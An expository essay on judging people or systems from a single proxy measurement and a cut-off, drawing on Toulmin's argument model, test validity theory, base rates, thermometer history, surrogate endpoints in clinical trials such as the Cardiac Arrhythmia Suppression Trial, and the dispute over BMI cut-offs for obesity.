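# Judging a Person or a System from a Single Proxy Measurement

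## How a measurement and a standard yield a conclusion

Experts often draw a conclusion about a person or system from a single indirect measurement and an agreed standard. A doctor may infer excess body fat from height and weight. A court may infer intellectual disability from an IQ score, and a company buying AI software may infer a model's skill at legal research from its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Such inferences take little time and money, and two experts who apply the same standard to the same number get the same answer. But that answer can be wrong about the individual even when the number is correct. Philosophers of argument, statisticians and specialists in educational testing have each worked out some of the conditions the inference must meet to succeed.

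Suppose a doctor knows only that an adult patient is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 98 kilograms. Dividing the weight in kilograms by the square of the height in metres gives a body mass index, or BMI, of 32. By convention, an adult with a BMI of 30 or more counts as obese, so the doctor concludes that the patient has excess body fat, although nobody has measured the patient's fat. Excess body fat is the target property, which is what the conclusion is about. BMI is a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of the target property because it is easier to obtain and they take it to indicate the target. The value of 30 is a cut-off, the agreed value of a proxy above or below which people draw a conclusion.

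In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin analyzed reasoning like the doctor's by imagining someone who challenges an assertion. The challenger first asks "What have you got to go on?", and the doctor answers with data, the height and the weight. The challenger may accept both figures and still ask "How do you get there?" More measurements would not answer that, so the doctor has to give a general rule, which Toulmin called a warrant. Here the warrant is roughly that an adult with a BMI of 30 or more may be taken to have excess body fat. Because few warrants hold without exception, the conclusion usually carries a qualifier such as "probably" or "presumably", and there are conditions of rebuttal, circumstances in which the warrant does not apply. If the challenger asks why anyone should accept the warrant, the doctor answers with its backing. *The Toulmin Argument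 Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains all six parts with Toulmin's own example, a man called Harry who may or may not be British.

| Part | Toulmin's example | The doctor's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | The patient has excess body fat |
| Data | Harry was born in Bermuda | Height 1.75 m, weight 98 kg |
| Warrant | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | An adult with a BMI of 30 or more will generally have excess body fat |
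| Backing | The statutes on British nationality | Studies that compared BMI with measured body fat |
| Qualifier | Presumably | Probably |
| Rebuttal | His parents were aliens, or he has become an American | Much of the patient's weight is muscle |

The doctor's unstated warrant is a rule for getting from the premises to the conclusion, and it covers every similar case. Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, argues that treating a warrant as one more premise misses what is useful in the idea. Some critics had objected that nobody can tell data and warrants apart in practice, but Hitchcock picked out the covering rule without difficulty in 49 of 50 arguments sampled at random from the English-language books of a university library.

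Because the rule about BMI is general, the doctor cannot support it by studying this patient's weight of 98 kilograms more closely. The doctor needs evidence from many other patients. Several different rules could also justify the same step. If the patient is a man over fifty who attends the clinic, the rule could cover all adults with a BMI of 30 or more, only men over fifty in that range, or only the clinic's patients in that range. Hitchcock advises asking whether anyone has established any of these rules, rather than which one the speaker had in mind.

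In the doctor's argument, the agreed standard serves as the warrant. The doctor will typically report the BMI and the conclusion but leave the rule unstated, or mention it only as a bare number. Toulmin observed that "data are appealed to explicitly, warrants implicitly", and the backing is usually even less visible than the warrant. A doctor learns the cut-off in training and may never read the studies behind it. This is reasonable, since no one could practise medicine if they had to re-establish every rule first. But it makes agreement among experts weak evidence for the standard, because doctors who all use 30 will agree about this patient whether or not a BMI of 30 is associated with excess fat.

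The backing a rule needs depends on the kind of rule it is. Verheij lists Toulmin's three examples: a taxonomy backs the rule that a whale will be a mammal, nationality law backs the rule that a Bermudan will be a Briton, and statistics on religious belief back the rule that a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. These kinds of backing are not interchangeable, and *Types of statistical arguments in empirical research in psychology* points out that citing a law to show that whales are mammals would be nonsensical. The doctor's standard is awkward because it looks like two kinds of rule at once. "An adult with a BMI of 32 is obese" can be true by classification, because a medical body has defined the word that way, and then the definition is all the backing it needs. "An adult with a BMI of 32 has excess body fat" is a factual generalisation, and only observations of people's fat can back it. A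 doctor who moves from the first sentence to the second treats a claim that could be false as if it were true by definition.

Rebuttal deserves more attention here than it gets in most arguments, because the expert has seen so little. If the patient is a muscular rower, the data are still true and the warrant is still sound as a general rule, but the conclusion is false. The muscle is a defeater, a fact about the case that makes the warrant fail there. In a passage that Verheij quotes, Toulmin distinguishes facts that support a claim from facts that rule out a defeater. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British, while the fact that his parents were not aliens only removes one way in which that presumption might fail. Similarly, learning that the patient has never lifted weights would hardly show excess fat by itself, but it would make the inference from BMI safer.

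The doctor could learn of the muscle only by direct examination, which means observing the individual closely enough to detect the target property or a defeater. A scan would measure the patient's fat, and a glance across the consulting room might reveal the muscle. Another of Toulmin's examples in Verheij concerns Anne, one of Jack's sisters, all of whom have red hair. Toulmin wrote that when the sisters are in view, one should "use one's eyes, not hunt up a chain of reasoning". When Anne is out of sight, the speaker has to rely on an earlier check, and her hair may have been dyed or turned white since. A doctor who has only a height and weight on a form also has to judge without looking. A 98-kilogram rower can have the same height and weight as someone with much more fat, so no further arithmetic on those two numbers will expose the defeater.

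### Reliability, validity and base rates

A doctor who distrusted the result might weigh the patient again. If the scale showed 98 kilograms a second and third time, the measurement would have high reliability, which is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. But the doctor would still draw the same false conclusion about the rower each time, because repeating a measurement guards against chance fluctuation in the proxy without testing the link between the proxy and the target property.

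Whether a measurement supports a conclusion is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation or use of a score. Validity requires some reliability, because a scale whose readings jumped by 20 kilograms from one minute to the next would support no interpretation of the patient's weight. But even a very reliable measurement may be valid for one purpose and poor for another. The same 98 kilograms could be an excellent basis for calculating a drug dose and a weak basis for a conclusion about fat. For this reason, Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026), in *The argument-based approach to validity*, object to the common demand that health researchers use a "valid measure". They argue that validity is a property of the interpretation of a score in a context of use, and that people in different contexts can respond differently to the same health measure.

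How often a conclusion is true also depends on information from outside the instrument and the patient, as an example from educational testing shows. *Argument Substance and Argument Structure in Educational Assessment* (Mislevy, 2003) applies Toulmin's layout of arguments to a student called Sue, who correctly answers a puzzle about which parakeets share a cage. The claim is that Sue has a high level of analytical reasoning. The warrant is that students with strong analytical reasoning tend to do well on such puzzles, and the backing consists of correlations between scores on these tests and college grades, performance on open-ended problems and employers' ratings. A lucky guess would be an alternative explanation, and finding that Sue spent less than ten seconds on the puzzle would be evidence for it.

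That warrant runs from the ability to the right answer, so inferring Sue's ability from her right answer means reasoning in the opposite direction. Mislevy describes this as reasoning back through the warrant, and it is why other explanations of the same answer have to be considered. The probabilities in the two directions can be very different. Nearly every student with a high level of analytical reasoning might solve an easy puzzle, but so might most students without it, and then a right answer would be weak evidence of that ability.

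Statisticians use separate terms for reasoning from a person's condition to the test result and from the result to the condition. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the target property whom it correctly marks as having it. Its specificity is the share of people without the property whom it correctly marks as lacking it. Measuring either requires people whose true condition is already known. The doctor knows only that the patient is above the cut-off, and so needs the predictive value, which is the share of people on one side of a cut-off about whom the conclusion is true. For people whom the test marks as having the property, this is called the positive predictive value. Calculating it from sensitivity and specificity also requires the base rate, which is the share of a population that has the property, regardless of test results.

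Suppose a test is right 90% of the time both for people with the property and for people without it, so that sensitivity and specificity are each 90%. Give it to 1,000 people from a population with a base rate of 5%. Fifty of them have the property, and the test correctly marks 45 of the fifty. The other 950 lack it, and the test wrongly marks 95 of those. That makes 140 positive results, of which 45 are correct, for a positive predictive value of about 32%. Now give the same test to 1,000 people from a population in which half have the property. It correctly marks 450 and wrongly marks 50, and the positive predictive value is 90%. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and base rate *b*, the general formula is:

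$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}$$

In both populations, a positive result multiplies the odds that a person has the property by *s*/(1 − *c*), which here is nine. Where the base rate is 5%, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to 9 to 19, which is still less than even. Where it is 50%, they rise from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1. The test is "90% accurate" in both populations, but a doctor who knows only that has almost no idea how far to trust a positive result.

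At the 5% base rate, 860 people get a negative result, and it is correct for 855 of them, or 99.4%. Most of that accuracy comes from the low base rate, since a doctor who skipped the test and declared everyone free of the property would be right 95% of the time.

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If doctors raised the BMI cut-off from 30 to 35, they would wrongly label fewer people as having excess fat but miss more people who have it. Specificity would rise and sensitivity would fall, while the base rate would not change.

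Backing for the doctor's argument that was gathered in one population may therefore not apply to another. If researchers tested a cut-off among patients at an obesity clinic, where excess fat is common, a doctor who applies it to a group in which excess fat is rare could be wrong more often. This could happen even if no patient in the second group is unusual, so checking patients one at a time for defeaters might not reveal the problem.

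### Kane's argument-based approach

The doctor's short inference depends on evidence about scales, fat, muscle and populations. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, developed a method for deciding what evidence to look for. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) gives the fullest statement of it. The person who wants to rely on a score first writes out the proposed interpretation and use as an argument, which Kane calls the interpretation/use argument. It includes every inference from the test responses to the final claim or decision, and the assumptions behind each. Validation then consists of checking whether the argument is coherent and complete and whether its inferences and assumptions are plausible. On this view, only the proposed interpretation or use can be valid or invalid, not the test or the score by itself, although some theorists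 still define validity as a property of the test.

In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complained that his field's literature gave testers plenty of instruction on how to collect each kind of evidence but very little on which kind to collect. Testers could therefore gather whatever was easiest, and they had no way to judge their progress. He compared them to airline passengers whose pilot announces that the compass and radio have failed and the plane is lost, but that a strong tailwind is helping it make excellent time. Writing out the argument first shows testers which evidence to collect, because each assumption in it calls for a particular kind.

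*Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the subject, describes the four inferences that Kane's framework identifies in any assessment. Scoring goes from a performance to a recorded score, generalisation from single scores to performance on the test as a whole, extrapolation from the test to real life, and decision from there to a choice about what to do. The doctor's case fits this framework fairly well. Scoring goes from the patient's body to a recorded 98 kilograms and 1.75 metres, and assumes that the scale is accurate and that someone measured the patient's height instead of asking for it. Generalisation treats that one weighing as typical of the patient's weight this month. Extrapolation goes from BMI to body fat. The decision might be to prescribe a weight-loss drug. A calibration record would support the scoring, repeated weighings the generalisation, studies of BMI against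 measured fat the extrapolation, and clinical trials of the drug the decision. Evidence for one inference can't replace evidence for another, so even an excellent drug trial would be no help to a patient whose extra weight was muscle.

Several general points in Kane's 2013 paper follow from laying out the steps this way. More ambitious claims tend to be more useful, but they need more support. "This patient has a BMI of 32" needs a scale and a tape measure, "this patient has excess body fat" needs the studies, and "this patient's fat will lead to diabetes" needs much more evidence still. Kane also separates interpretations from uses. Evidence that a high BMI indicates excess fat does not by itself justify any particular use of BMI, because the case for a use must also consider its consequences, which can be bad enough to make the use unacceptable. If an insurer charged heavier customers more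 and drove them away from medical care, that would count against the insurer's practice, but it would not show that BMI is a poor indicator of fat.

People who rely on scores make most of these inferences without noticing. In *Introduction to Validity Argument in Language Testing and Assessment*, Chapelle and Voss list inferences that users of language tests make implicitly, including that the score would be much the same on another occasion or with another rater, and that it indicates the attribute the test's developer has stated. Users typically take that attribute from the test's name, which is poor backing for the inference, though a busy admissions officer may have nothing else to go on.

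Critics of Kane's approach usually complain that it takes too much work. Chapelle and Voss report that some language testers have found it hard to adopt, partly because they must state the basis for their interpretations in more detail than they are used to, and *The interpretation-use argument* records a criticism that its flexibility makes it impractical. Kane's 1990 advice to concentrate on the assumptions that look most doubtful at the outset partly answers the complaint. It shortens the doctor's work considerably. Few people would dispute the reading on a clinic's scale, or that a patient who weighs 98 kilograms today will weigh about the same next week, so the doctor can concentrate on the doubtful step from body mass index to body fat.

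## What must connect the measurement to the property

The doctor's inference from a BMI of 32 to excess body fat is doubtful, but researchers can check it with a scan, which gives a separate estimate of body fat. Psychologists have no comparable scan for anxiety or intelligence, so they have had to ask more generally what makes a number a measure of something nobody can observe, and they have not agreed on an answer.

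### Networks, causes and consequences

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, began with the case where a psychologist has no trustworthy criterion to compare a test with. They used the word "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety, that psychologists postulate in people and expect to show up in test performance. A construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. Some of these laws may connect it only to other constructs, but the system as a whole must connect to things that anyone can observe. They called this system of laws a nomological network. In their view, a test measures a construct to the extent that its scores relate to other observations as the network predicts.

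Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. In their example, the scores also correlate 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, and 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the students' thinking. People with a diagnosed anxiety state score higher on average than depressed people or psychopaths. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, although they should correlate with these if the test measured ambition. None of these findings would settle the matter alone, but together they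 fit anxiety much better than ambition.

This approach can explain how people come to trust a measure more than the standard they first checked it against. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. But suppose a child scores 135 today and three teachers complain that the child is stupid. Cronbach and Meehl would look for something else, such as personality or study habits, that was holding back the child's schoolwork or misleading the teachers, rather than conclude that the test had failed. Anyone who defined a test's validity as agreement with its original criterion would have to accept the teachers' judgment over the score.

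The main objection is that psychology's networks are too loose to identify a single attribute. Cronbach and Meehl themselves admitted that psychologists work with "crude, half-explicit formulations". Denny Borsboom argues in his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, that if all we know about intelligence is that it goes with more general knowledge and less crime, then many other attributes, such as years of schooling, fit the description equally well. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that researchers use the term "construct validity" widely but hardly ever test measures against a network as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

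Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, replaced the network with two conditions. An instrument is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the instrument's readings. The best argument for this view is that measurement runs from the world to the instrument, while correlation has no direction. Borsboom points out in the thesis that height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, but stepping on a scale does not measure height. The loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning might even correlate perfectly, because both depend on the strength of the discharge and its distance, but recording the thunder would still not measure the light. Correlations also depend on the sample. If a carpenter measures rods that are all the same length, the readings cannot correlate with the lengths,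 because neither varies, even though the ruler works properly.

Borsboom concedes that it is difficult to prove or refute that an attribute exists and affects the scores. For intelligence, he claims only that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their scores, and he denies that a person's intelligence causes that person's score. A court deciding about one defendant may need more than a claim about differences between people.

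A bigger problem for the doctor is that a proxy can easily meet the two conditions. Body fat exists, and adding fat to a body adds weight, so BMI is a valid measure of body fat. By the same reasoning, it is a valid measure of muscle. Borsboom accepts that validity, as he defines it, does not come in degrees, and he leaves the question of how well an instrument measures something to the technical literature. But the doctor's mistake about the rower was entirely about how well BMI measures body fat.

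By contrast, Samuel Messick, a psychologist at Educational Testing Service, defined validity broadly. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he called it an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretations people put on scores and the actions they take, covering six aspects that range from the test's content to the social consequences of using it. His most practical contribution was to name two ways any assessment can go wrong. A test may leave out part of the construct, which he called construct underrepresentation, or its scores may also reflect something else, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. For example, heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge lower poor readers' scores. Irrelevant factors can also raise scores, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test, or when muscle raises the rower's BMI.

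Messick argues that because schools and employers act on test scores, someone has to justify the action as well as the interpretation. The testing profession has largely followed him. Petersen's *Validity* quotes the 2014 edition of the profession's standards, which includes a test's proposed uses in its definition of validity. Borsboom objects that this makes "validity" cover too many questions, including two that Kane keeps separate: what a score means and whether anyone should act on it. Messick partly answered this by treating harm from a flaw in the test, such as the reading demands, as a measurement problem and harm from accurate scores as a social policy problem. But making that distinction requires judging a score's accuracy separately from its consequences, which is roughly what Borsboom wanted.

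Much of this dispute is about what the word "validity" should name, and the doctor doesn't need to settle it. Borsboom agrees that when scores relate to other observations as a theory predicts, this is evidence for the causal claim, though he doesn't define validity that way. So the doctor can ask whether fat affects BMI and look for the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl described. The doctor then has to ask Messick's question about what else affects BMI before concluding anything about the patient.

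### Thermometers before anyone knew the temperature

All this evidence still has to begin with some measurement that people trust, and physicists once lacked one for temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, describes the problem. Early experimenters could not observe temperature as a number, so they inferred it from something they could see, such as the height of a column of liquid. This required a law that gives the temperature for each height. To discover or test the law, they needed to know the true temperature at various heights. But they could get that only from a thermometer they already trusted, and they did not yet have one.

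This was a practical problem because thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings at the same temperature. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers can all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, since their makers choose those marks. But when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to determine true temperature by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the mixture's temperature. Where the calculation gave 40 degrees, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton objected in 1808 that mixing water was of little use until someone had established whether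 this was true, which would itself require a thermometer.

In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5 and one made with another kind read 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees, so Regnault chose air for temperatures above 100.

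Regnault's test requires almost no theory of heat, only the assumption that a real quantity has one value in one situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that Regnault showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, but not that it was correct. He was also fortunate that the test singled out one type of thermometer. Two types might each have been consistent but disagreed with each other, or every type might have been inconsistent.

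Cronbach and Meehl use the later evidence for thermometers to illustrate their own approach. People began with the sensation of heat and found that mercury roughly followed it. They then found that mercury gave more regular results than the sensation did, for instance in the melting points of different samples of the same material. Eventually the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, accounted for mercury's expansion. By then nobody would have corrected a thermometer by touch. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, in which people use an imperfect standard to build a better one and then use the new standard to correct the old. Some philosophers conclude from such histories that measurements can only cohere with one another. Isaac (2018), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, replies that successful measurement still yields limited but true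 knowledge of stable "fixed points" in the world.

Whichever of them is right, someone with no independent check on a proxy can test it for consistency, as Regnault did, but the test has the same limits it had for him. It gives good reason to reject an inconsistent proxy but only weak reason to believe a consistent one. Agreement between two different proxies is better evidence, if they would not both go wrong in the same way. When the potter Josiah Wedgwood proposed a scale for the heat of furnaces, his critics preferred other standards. According to NYU's notes, Chang considers those standards as poorly established as Wedgwood's own, and thinks their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Two intelligence tests may agree merely because their questions are similar, which would be equally uninformative. Psychologists also have no counterpart to the kinetic theory that would explain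 why the scores change as they do.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Doctors who study heart attacks have an independent check, because they can count deaths. By the 1980s they knew that heart attack survivors who had many premature ventricular beats (heartbeats out of step with the normal rhythm) were unusually likely to die suddenly. Fleming and DeMets's *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) reports an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the beats. NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) recalls that doctors reasoned that since premature beats meant a higher risk of sudden death, drugs that removed the beats should reduce the risk. American regulators approved the drugs only for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, but more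 than 200,000 people a year eventually took them. Many doctors thought a trial would be unethical because it would deny some patients a treatment that obviously worked.

The trial went ahead anyway. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) gave the full results for two of the drugs. The investigators first tried the drugs openly on each patient and kept only the patients whose premature beats the drugs suppressed (by 80 to 90%, according to 2 Minute Medicine). They then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a matching placebo, so a drug had already improved the proxy for every patient in both groups. After an average of ten months, 89 of the 1,498 patients had died.

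| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or about 2.4 times as high. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, write that the drugs tripled the death rate, which is somewhat too strong. Chance would very rarely produce a gap in arrhythmic deaths as large as 43 to 16. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths. They went on to test moricizine, which also raised the risk of death.

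Echt and colleagues did not know how the drugs killed people. If the premature beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would not have helped, but that alone would not explain the additional deaths. Fleming and DeMets think that when a proxy misleads doctors about a treatment, the most likely reason is usually an unintended effect of the treatment that is separate from the disease. The excess of deaths from cardiac causes other than arrhythmia fits that explanation, since doctors could hardly have predicted those deaths from a count of premature beats.

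The doctors' warrant was that a patient with few premature beats will generally have a lower risk of sudden death. The backing was good, but it came from observing which patients had the beats and which died. Before the trial, nobody had compared deaths among patients whose beats a drug had suppressed with deaths among similar patients who had not taken the drug.

### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers call a proxy that stands in for the outcome patients care about a surrogate endpoint. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper, because researchers need not wait for enough patients to die. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice stated a condition for when the substitution is safe:

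$$f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$$

Here *T* is the true outcome, such as how long a patient survives, *S* is the surrogate, such as premature beats per hour, and *Z* is the treatment, either drug or placebo. *f* stands for a probability distribution, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is therefore the distribution of survival times among patients with a particular beat count and treatment, and the right side is the distribution among patients with that beat count, whatever their treatment. If the two are equal, the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on survival, so once you know a patient's beat count, knowing which treatment they took doesn't help you predict their survival. Prentice also required the surrogate to predict the outcome, because otherwise an irrelevant measurement could satisfy the equation whenever a treatment had no effect.

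The trial violates the condition, and a little arithmetic shows why. If the condition held, the risk of death in each group would depend only on how many of its patients had each beat count:

$$P(\text{death} \mid Z) = \sum_{s} P(\text{death} \mid S = s)\, P(S = s \mid Z)$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of death over ten months is 2% for patients with few premature beats and 6% for patients with many. Suppose also that 90% of patients on the drug have few beats, compared with 20% of those on placebo. The formula then gives a death rate of 2.4% on the drug and 5.2% on placebo. With other figures, the rate would still be lower on the drug, as long as fewer beats go with a lower risk and the drug reduces the beats. In the real trial, the death rate was higher on the drug. So for at least some beat counts, patients on the drug must have been more likely to die than patients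 on placebo with the same count.

Fleming and DeMets warn that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". They observe that researchers can usually verify that a surrogate predicts the outcome, but not that it captures the whole effect of a treatment. One of their examples is the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The count improved significantly in seven of eight large trials in which the treatment slowed progression to AIDS or death, and in six of eight in which it did not. An improved count was therefore only 7/6 times as likely with a treatment that worked as with one that did not, so by the rule for odds in the previous section, it should hardly change anyone's opinion of the treatment.

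In a four-year trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, sodium fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35%, but the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, against 24 in the placebo group. The researchers concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but more brittle. A surrogate can also hide a benefit. In children with a rare immune disorder, interferon gamma cut the rate of serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on bacteria-killing in laboratory tests, even though doctors had expected the drug to work by increasing it. The trial's original plan would have kept the control group on placebo too briefly to compare infections, and the researchers would probably have discarded an effective drug.

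### Surrogates that work

The examples so far are all failures, but some surrogates have proved useful, and medicine would move very slowly if every trial had to count deaths. DeMets and colleagues, though wary of surrogates, accept blood pressure as a validated one in trials of drugs for hypertension. High blood pressure had long predicted heart disease and stroke, but premature beats had a similar record before the trial. The evidence for blood pressure is stronger because researchers also lowered it with drugs and recorded what happened to the patients. In the Hypertension Detection and Follow-up Program, a treatment programme that began with diuretics reduced total mortality by 17% among people with mild hypertension. A later trial in older people, also with low-dose diuretics, confirmed benefits for survival, non-fatal heart attacks and stroke.

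Even this success does not automatically carry over to the next drug. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets warned that two newer and much more expensive classes of drug made up nearly half of hypertension treatment, although no completed trial had tested whether either prevented heart disease in people who did not yet have it. In 2020 DeMets and colleagues held that researchers validate a surrogate for a particular drug or class of drugs, because another drug may have harmful effects of its own. *Z* in Prentice's equation stands for a particular treatment, so researchers must check the surrogate again for each new treatment.

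When a proxy is used to judge treatments, the check also has to compare treatments rather than individual patients. Cancer patients whose tumours shrink during treatment live longer than those whose tumours do not, but this may simply be because they are healthier. Many researchers took the difference as proof that tumour shrinkage was a good surrogate for survival. A better test is whether the treatments that shrink more tumours also extend life more. DeMets and colleagues report this comparison for 24 randomised trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack cancer. With each trial as one data point, the correlation between the effect on tumour response and the effect on survival was only 0.57, with a margin of error from 0.23 to 0.89.

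Cronbach and Meehl noticed the same problem in schools. If coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test and also improves their schoolwork, the higher scores still mean what they meant before. But if it raises only the scores, the test was a poor measure of intellectual functioning. A single score does not show which kind of coaching a pupil had. The same worry arises when developers train an AI model towards a test.

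Suppose the doctor's 98-kilogram patient takes a diuretic and loses three kilograms of water. The patient's BMI falls from 32 to 31, but the amount of fat stays the same. Surveys that compare BMI with fat in thousands of people would not reveal this, however high the correlation, because they compare different people and do not track changes in any one person. To read the lower BMI as less fat, the doctor needs studies that measured people's fat before and after they lost weight by the same means.

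## What a conventional cut-off can and cannot show

Even with excellent studies of BMI and body fat, a doctor would still have to choose a cut-off. Nothing in the body changes suddenly at the conventional cut-off of 30. For someone 1.75 metres tall, a BMI of 30 corresponds to 91.9 kilograms, so a person of that height who weighs 91.5 kilograms can cross it by drinking a litre of water. Measurement Toolkit's *Body mass index* describes risk as rising continuously with BMI and calls the cut-offs "merely a convenience for public health and clinical use".

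People choose where to put the line. Once they have chosen, and have settled what they mean by excess fat, it is a matter of fact how many people above the line have it and how many below. A sensible choice weighs the two errors against each other. Suppose that wrongly telling someone they have excess fat does an amount of harm *L*, that missing someone's excess fat does harm *M*, and that a share *p* of the people with a given BMI have excess fat. Labelling everyone with that BMI does an average harm of (1 − *p*)*L*, and labelling none of them does an average harm of *pM*. Labelling is therefore the less harmful policy when

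$$p > \frac{L}{L+M}$$

If missing a case is three times as bad as a false label, the doctor should label people once the chance of excess fat exceeds one in four. If the false label is three times as bad, the chance has to exceed three in four. Surveys can establish *p* for each BMI, but setting *L* and *M* requires a judgment about how bad each outcome is. A court that uses an IQ of 70 to decide whether the state may execute a defendant weighs very different harms from a doctor deciding whether to measure a patient's waist.

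The BMI cut-off of 30 for obesity comes from the British physician John Garrow, who sorted obesity into categories by health risk. International nutrition experts later adopted the same boundaries. WHO's *Physical status* (1995), an expert committee's report, recommended body measurements as cheap, portable and non-invasive, and the committee thought pragmatic cut-offs were enough for interpreting an adult's BMI. Because Garrow based his categories on health risk, a doctor who infers excess fat from a BMI of 30 is using the cut-off for something other than its original purpose.

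The relation between BMI, fat and risk also differs between populations. A WHO consultation concluded this about Asian populations in *Appropriate body-mass index for Asian populations and its implications for policy* (2004), and many doctors and researchers now use a cut-off of 27.5 instead of 30 for Asian adults. *Diagnostic Performance of BMI and Waist Circumference in Detecting Excess Adiposity* (Lin, Tandar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cut-offs using a national survey of 10,747 American adults aged 20 to 59 who had undergone DXA, a low-dose X-ray scan that estimates body fat. It counted at least 30% fat in men and 42% in women as excess. Among Asian adults, a cut-off of 30 identified 38% of the people with excess fat, and a cut-off of 27.5 identified 62%. The lower cut-off also wrongly labelled more people, and the share of Asian adults above the cut-off who had excess fat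 fell from 62% to 53%.

Waist measurements offer the same trade. These are the results for the whole sample, with the two kinds of predictive value in the last two columns:

| Line | Sensitivity | Specificity | "Excess fat" true above the line | "No excess fat" true below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMI of 30 | 74.6% | 82.2% | 67.0% | 87.0% |
| Waist of 102 cm (men) or 88 cm (women) | 88.5% | 66.7% | 56.4% | 92.3% |
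| Waist of 94 cm (men; 90 cm for Asian men) or 80 cm (women) | 98.5% | 39.9% | 44.3% | 98.2% |
| Waist half of height | 99.5% | 33.0% | 41.9% | 99.3% |

(The predictive values imply that about 33% of the sample had excess fat, although the paper gives 36.4%. At 36.4%, the 67% for BMI would be 71%.)

Most of the difference in sensitivity between BMI and waist measures in Lin and colleagues' study comes from where the cut-offs are set. The study concludes that waist measures are more sensitive and may suit screening better, but BMI and waist size perform almost equally when compared without cut-offs. If you pick one person with excess fat and one without it at random, the person with excess fat has the higher BMI 87.6% of the time and the larger waist 88.2% of the time. A lower BMI cut-off would also have caught more people.

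### The dispute over the line of 30

In January 2025 a commission of 58 experts, organised with the journal *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology*, rejected BMI as a measure of an individual's health. Its report, *Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity* (Rubino, Cummings and colleagues, 2025), limits BMI to population statistics and screening. Under its criteria, if a patient's BMI is high, the doctor should confirm excess fat by measuring it directly or by finding a high waist circumference, waist-to-hip ratio or waist-to-height ratio. Above a BMI of 40, the doctor may assume excess fat. Two high waist measures also count as excess fat, whatever the patient's BMI. Ninety-eight per cent of the commissioners agreed to restrict BMI in this way, and 76 organisations endorsed the recommendations. Such agreement is no better evidence for the new standard than it was for the old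 one, so researchers need to compare the two by applying both to the same people.

Aryee and colleagues did this three months later for American adults aged 20 to 59. In *Prevalence of obesity with and without confirmation of excess adiposity* (JAMA, 2025), they report that about 98% of those whom BMI marked as obese had excess fat, as confirmed by either a large waist or a DXA scan. The physician Schwenk concluded that the additional measurements seem unnecessary in routine practice, though athletes might deserve special assessment. In *Preclinical and clinical obesity*, Schiborn, Hu and colleagues (2026) call the confirmation step "not informative", because at least one other body measurement confirmed practically every case of obesity by BMI in an American survey and a German cohort. The muscular rower is a real exception, but rowers of that build are evidently rare among people with a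 BMI above 30.

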